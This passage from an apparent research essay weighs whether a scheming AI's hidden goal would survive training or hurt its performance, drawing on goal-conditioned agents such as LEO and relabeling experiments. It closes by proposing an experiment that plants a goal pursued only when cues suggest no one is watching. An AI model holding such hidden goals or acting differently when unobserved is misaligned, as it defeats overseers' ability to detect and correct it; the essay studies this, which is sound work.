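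The robots that kept reaching for a bowl after their instructions changed are a counterexample. They usually still had the skills for the new task, but couldn't apply them from where they were. Both kinds of agent received the goal as an input, so receiving it that way isn't enough to create a clean slot for it. Perhaps the game-playing agent did better because its training was more varied, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

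LEO also provides the sceptics' best evidence, because late fusion may explain why it did worse on many easy goals. On the full game, LEO stopped improving after about 500 million steps, while the version with an added goal-input network kept improving. Matthews and colleagues suggest that LEO's shared layers had run out of capacity. They see a basic trade-off between concentrating on one goal and learning about all of them, which is close to Millidge's point.

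The interference in LEO shows that sharing a network between goals can hurt performance, but it is weak evidence that adding a single hidden goal would. LEO calculates values for all 512 goals at every step, while a schemer would have to keep track of only its own goal and what its overseers want. A hidden goal in the weights could also influence the computation from the first layer, so it need not suffer from being combined with the state too late.

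### Where the comparison breaks down

These agents had already trained on many goals, which is a large part of why adding another took little extra training. Relabeling also calculates a reward for each added goal and trains the agent on it, but nobody would do that for a schemer's hidden goal. The schemer would have to pursue it using skills learned for other purposes, so goals withheld from training are a closer comparison. Veeriah and colleagues' agents reached 60% of their withheld goals, but those goals came from the same grid world as the training goals. Taking over a data centre may have much less in common with answering customers' questions than those two sets of goals had with each other.

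The agents also received their goal as an input, so a user could change their behaviour without changing their weights. A schemer, by contrast, would need a lasting goal that training had stored in its weights. An agent that pursues whatever goal it is given might have flexible skills and no goal of its own. Language models resemble these agents in that they take instructions and learn from text by people with many different aims. Their ability to follow many instructions is good evidence of reusable skill but weak evidence about whether they have some further goal.

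Finally, the agents had no reason to hide anything. The robot arm didn't have to consider whether the box was a trap, or push it convincingly towards one target while planning to move it to another. The burdens that Carlsmith considers most important, such as checking for opportunities and keeping a story consistent, are therefore missing from every relabeling experiment.

Researchers could train two identical networks on the same commanded goals, and give one of them an extra goal to pursue only when a cue suggests that nobody is scoring it. They could make the cue unreliable, so that the agent has to put effort into distinguishing real opportunities from traps. Comparing the two agents on the commanded goals would show how much the hidden goal reduces performance, and further training on those goals alone would show whether the hidden goal disappears. Repeating the experiment with smaller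 networks, and with training on fewer goals, would test whether shared skill is what keeps the loss in performance small. Because the researchers would have planted the hidden goal, the result would be evidence about whether such a goal can survive training, but much weaker evidence about whether one would arise.
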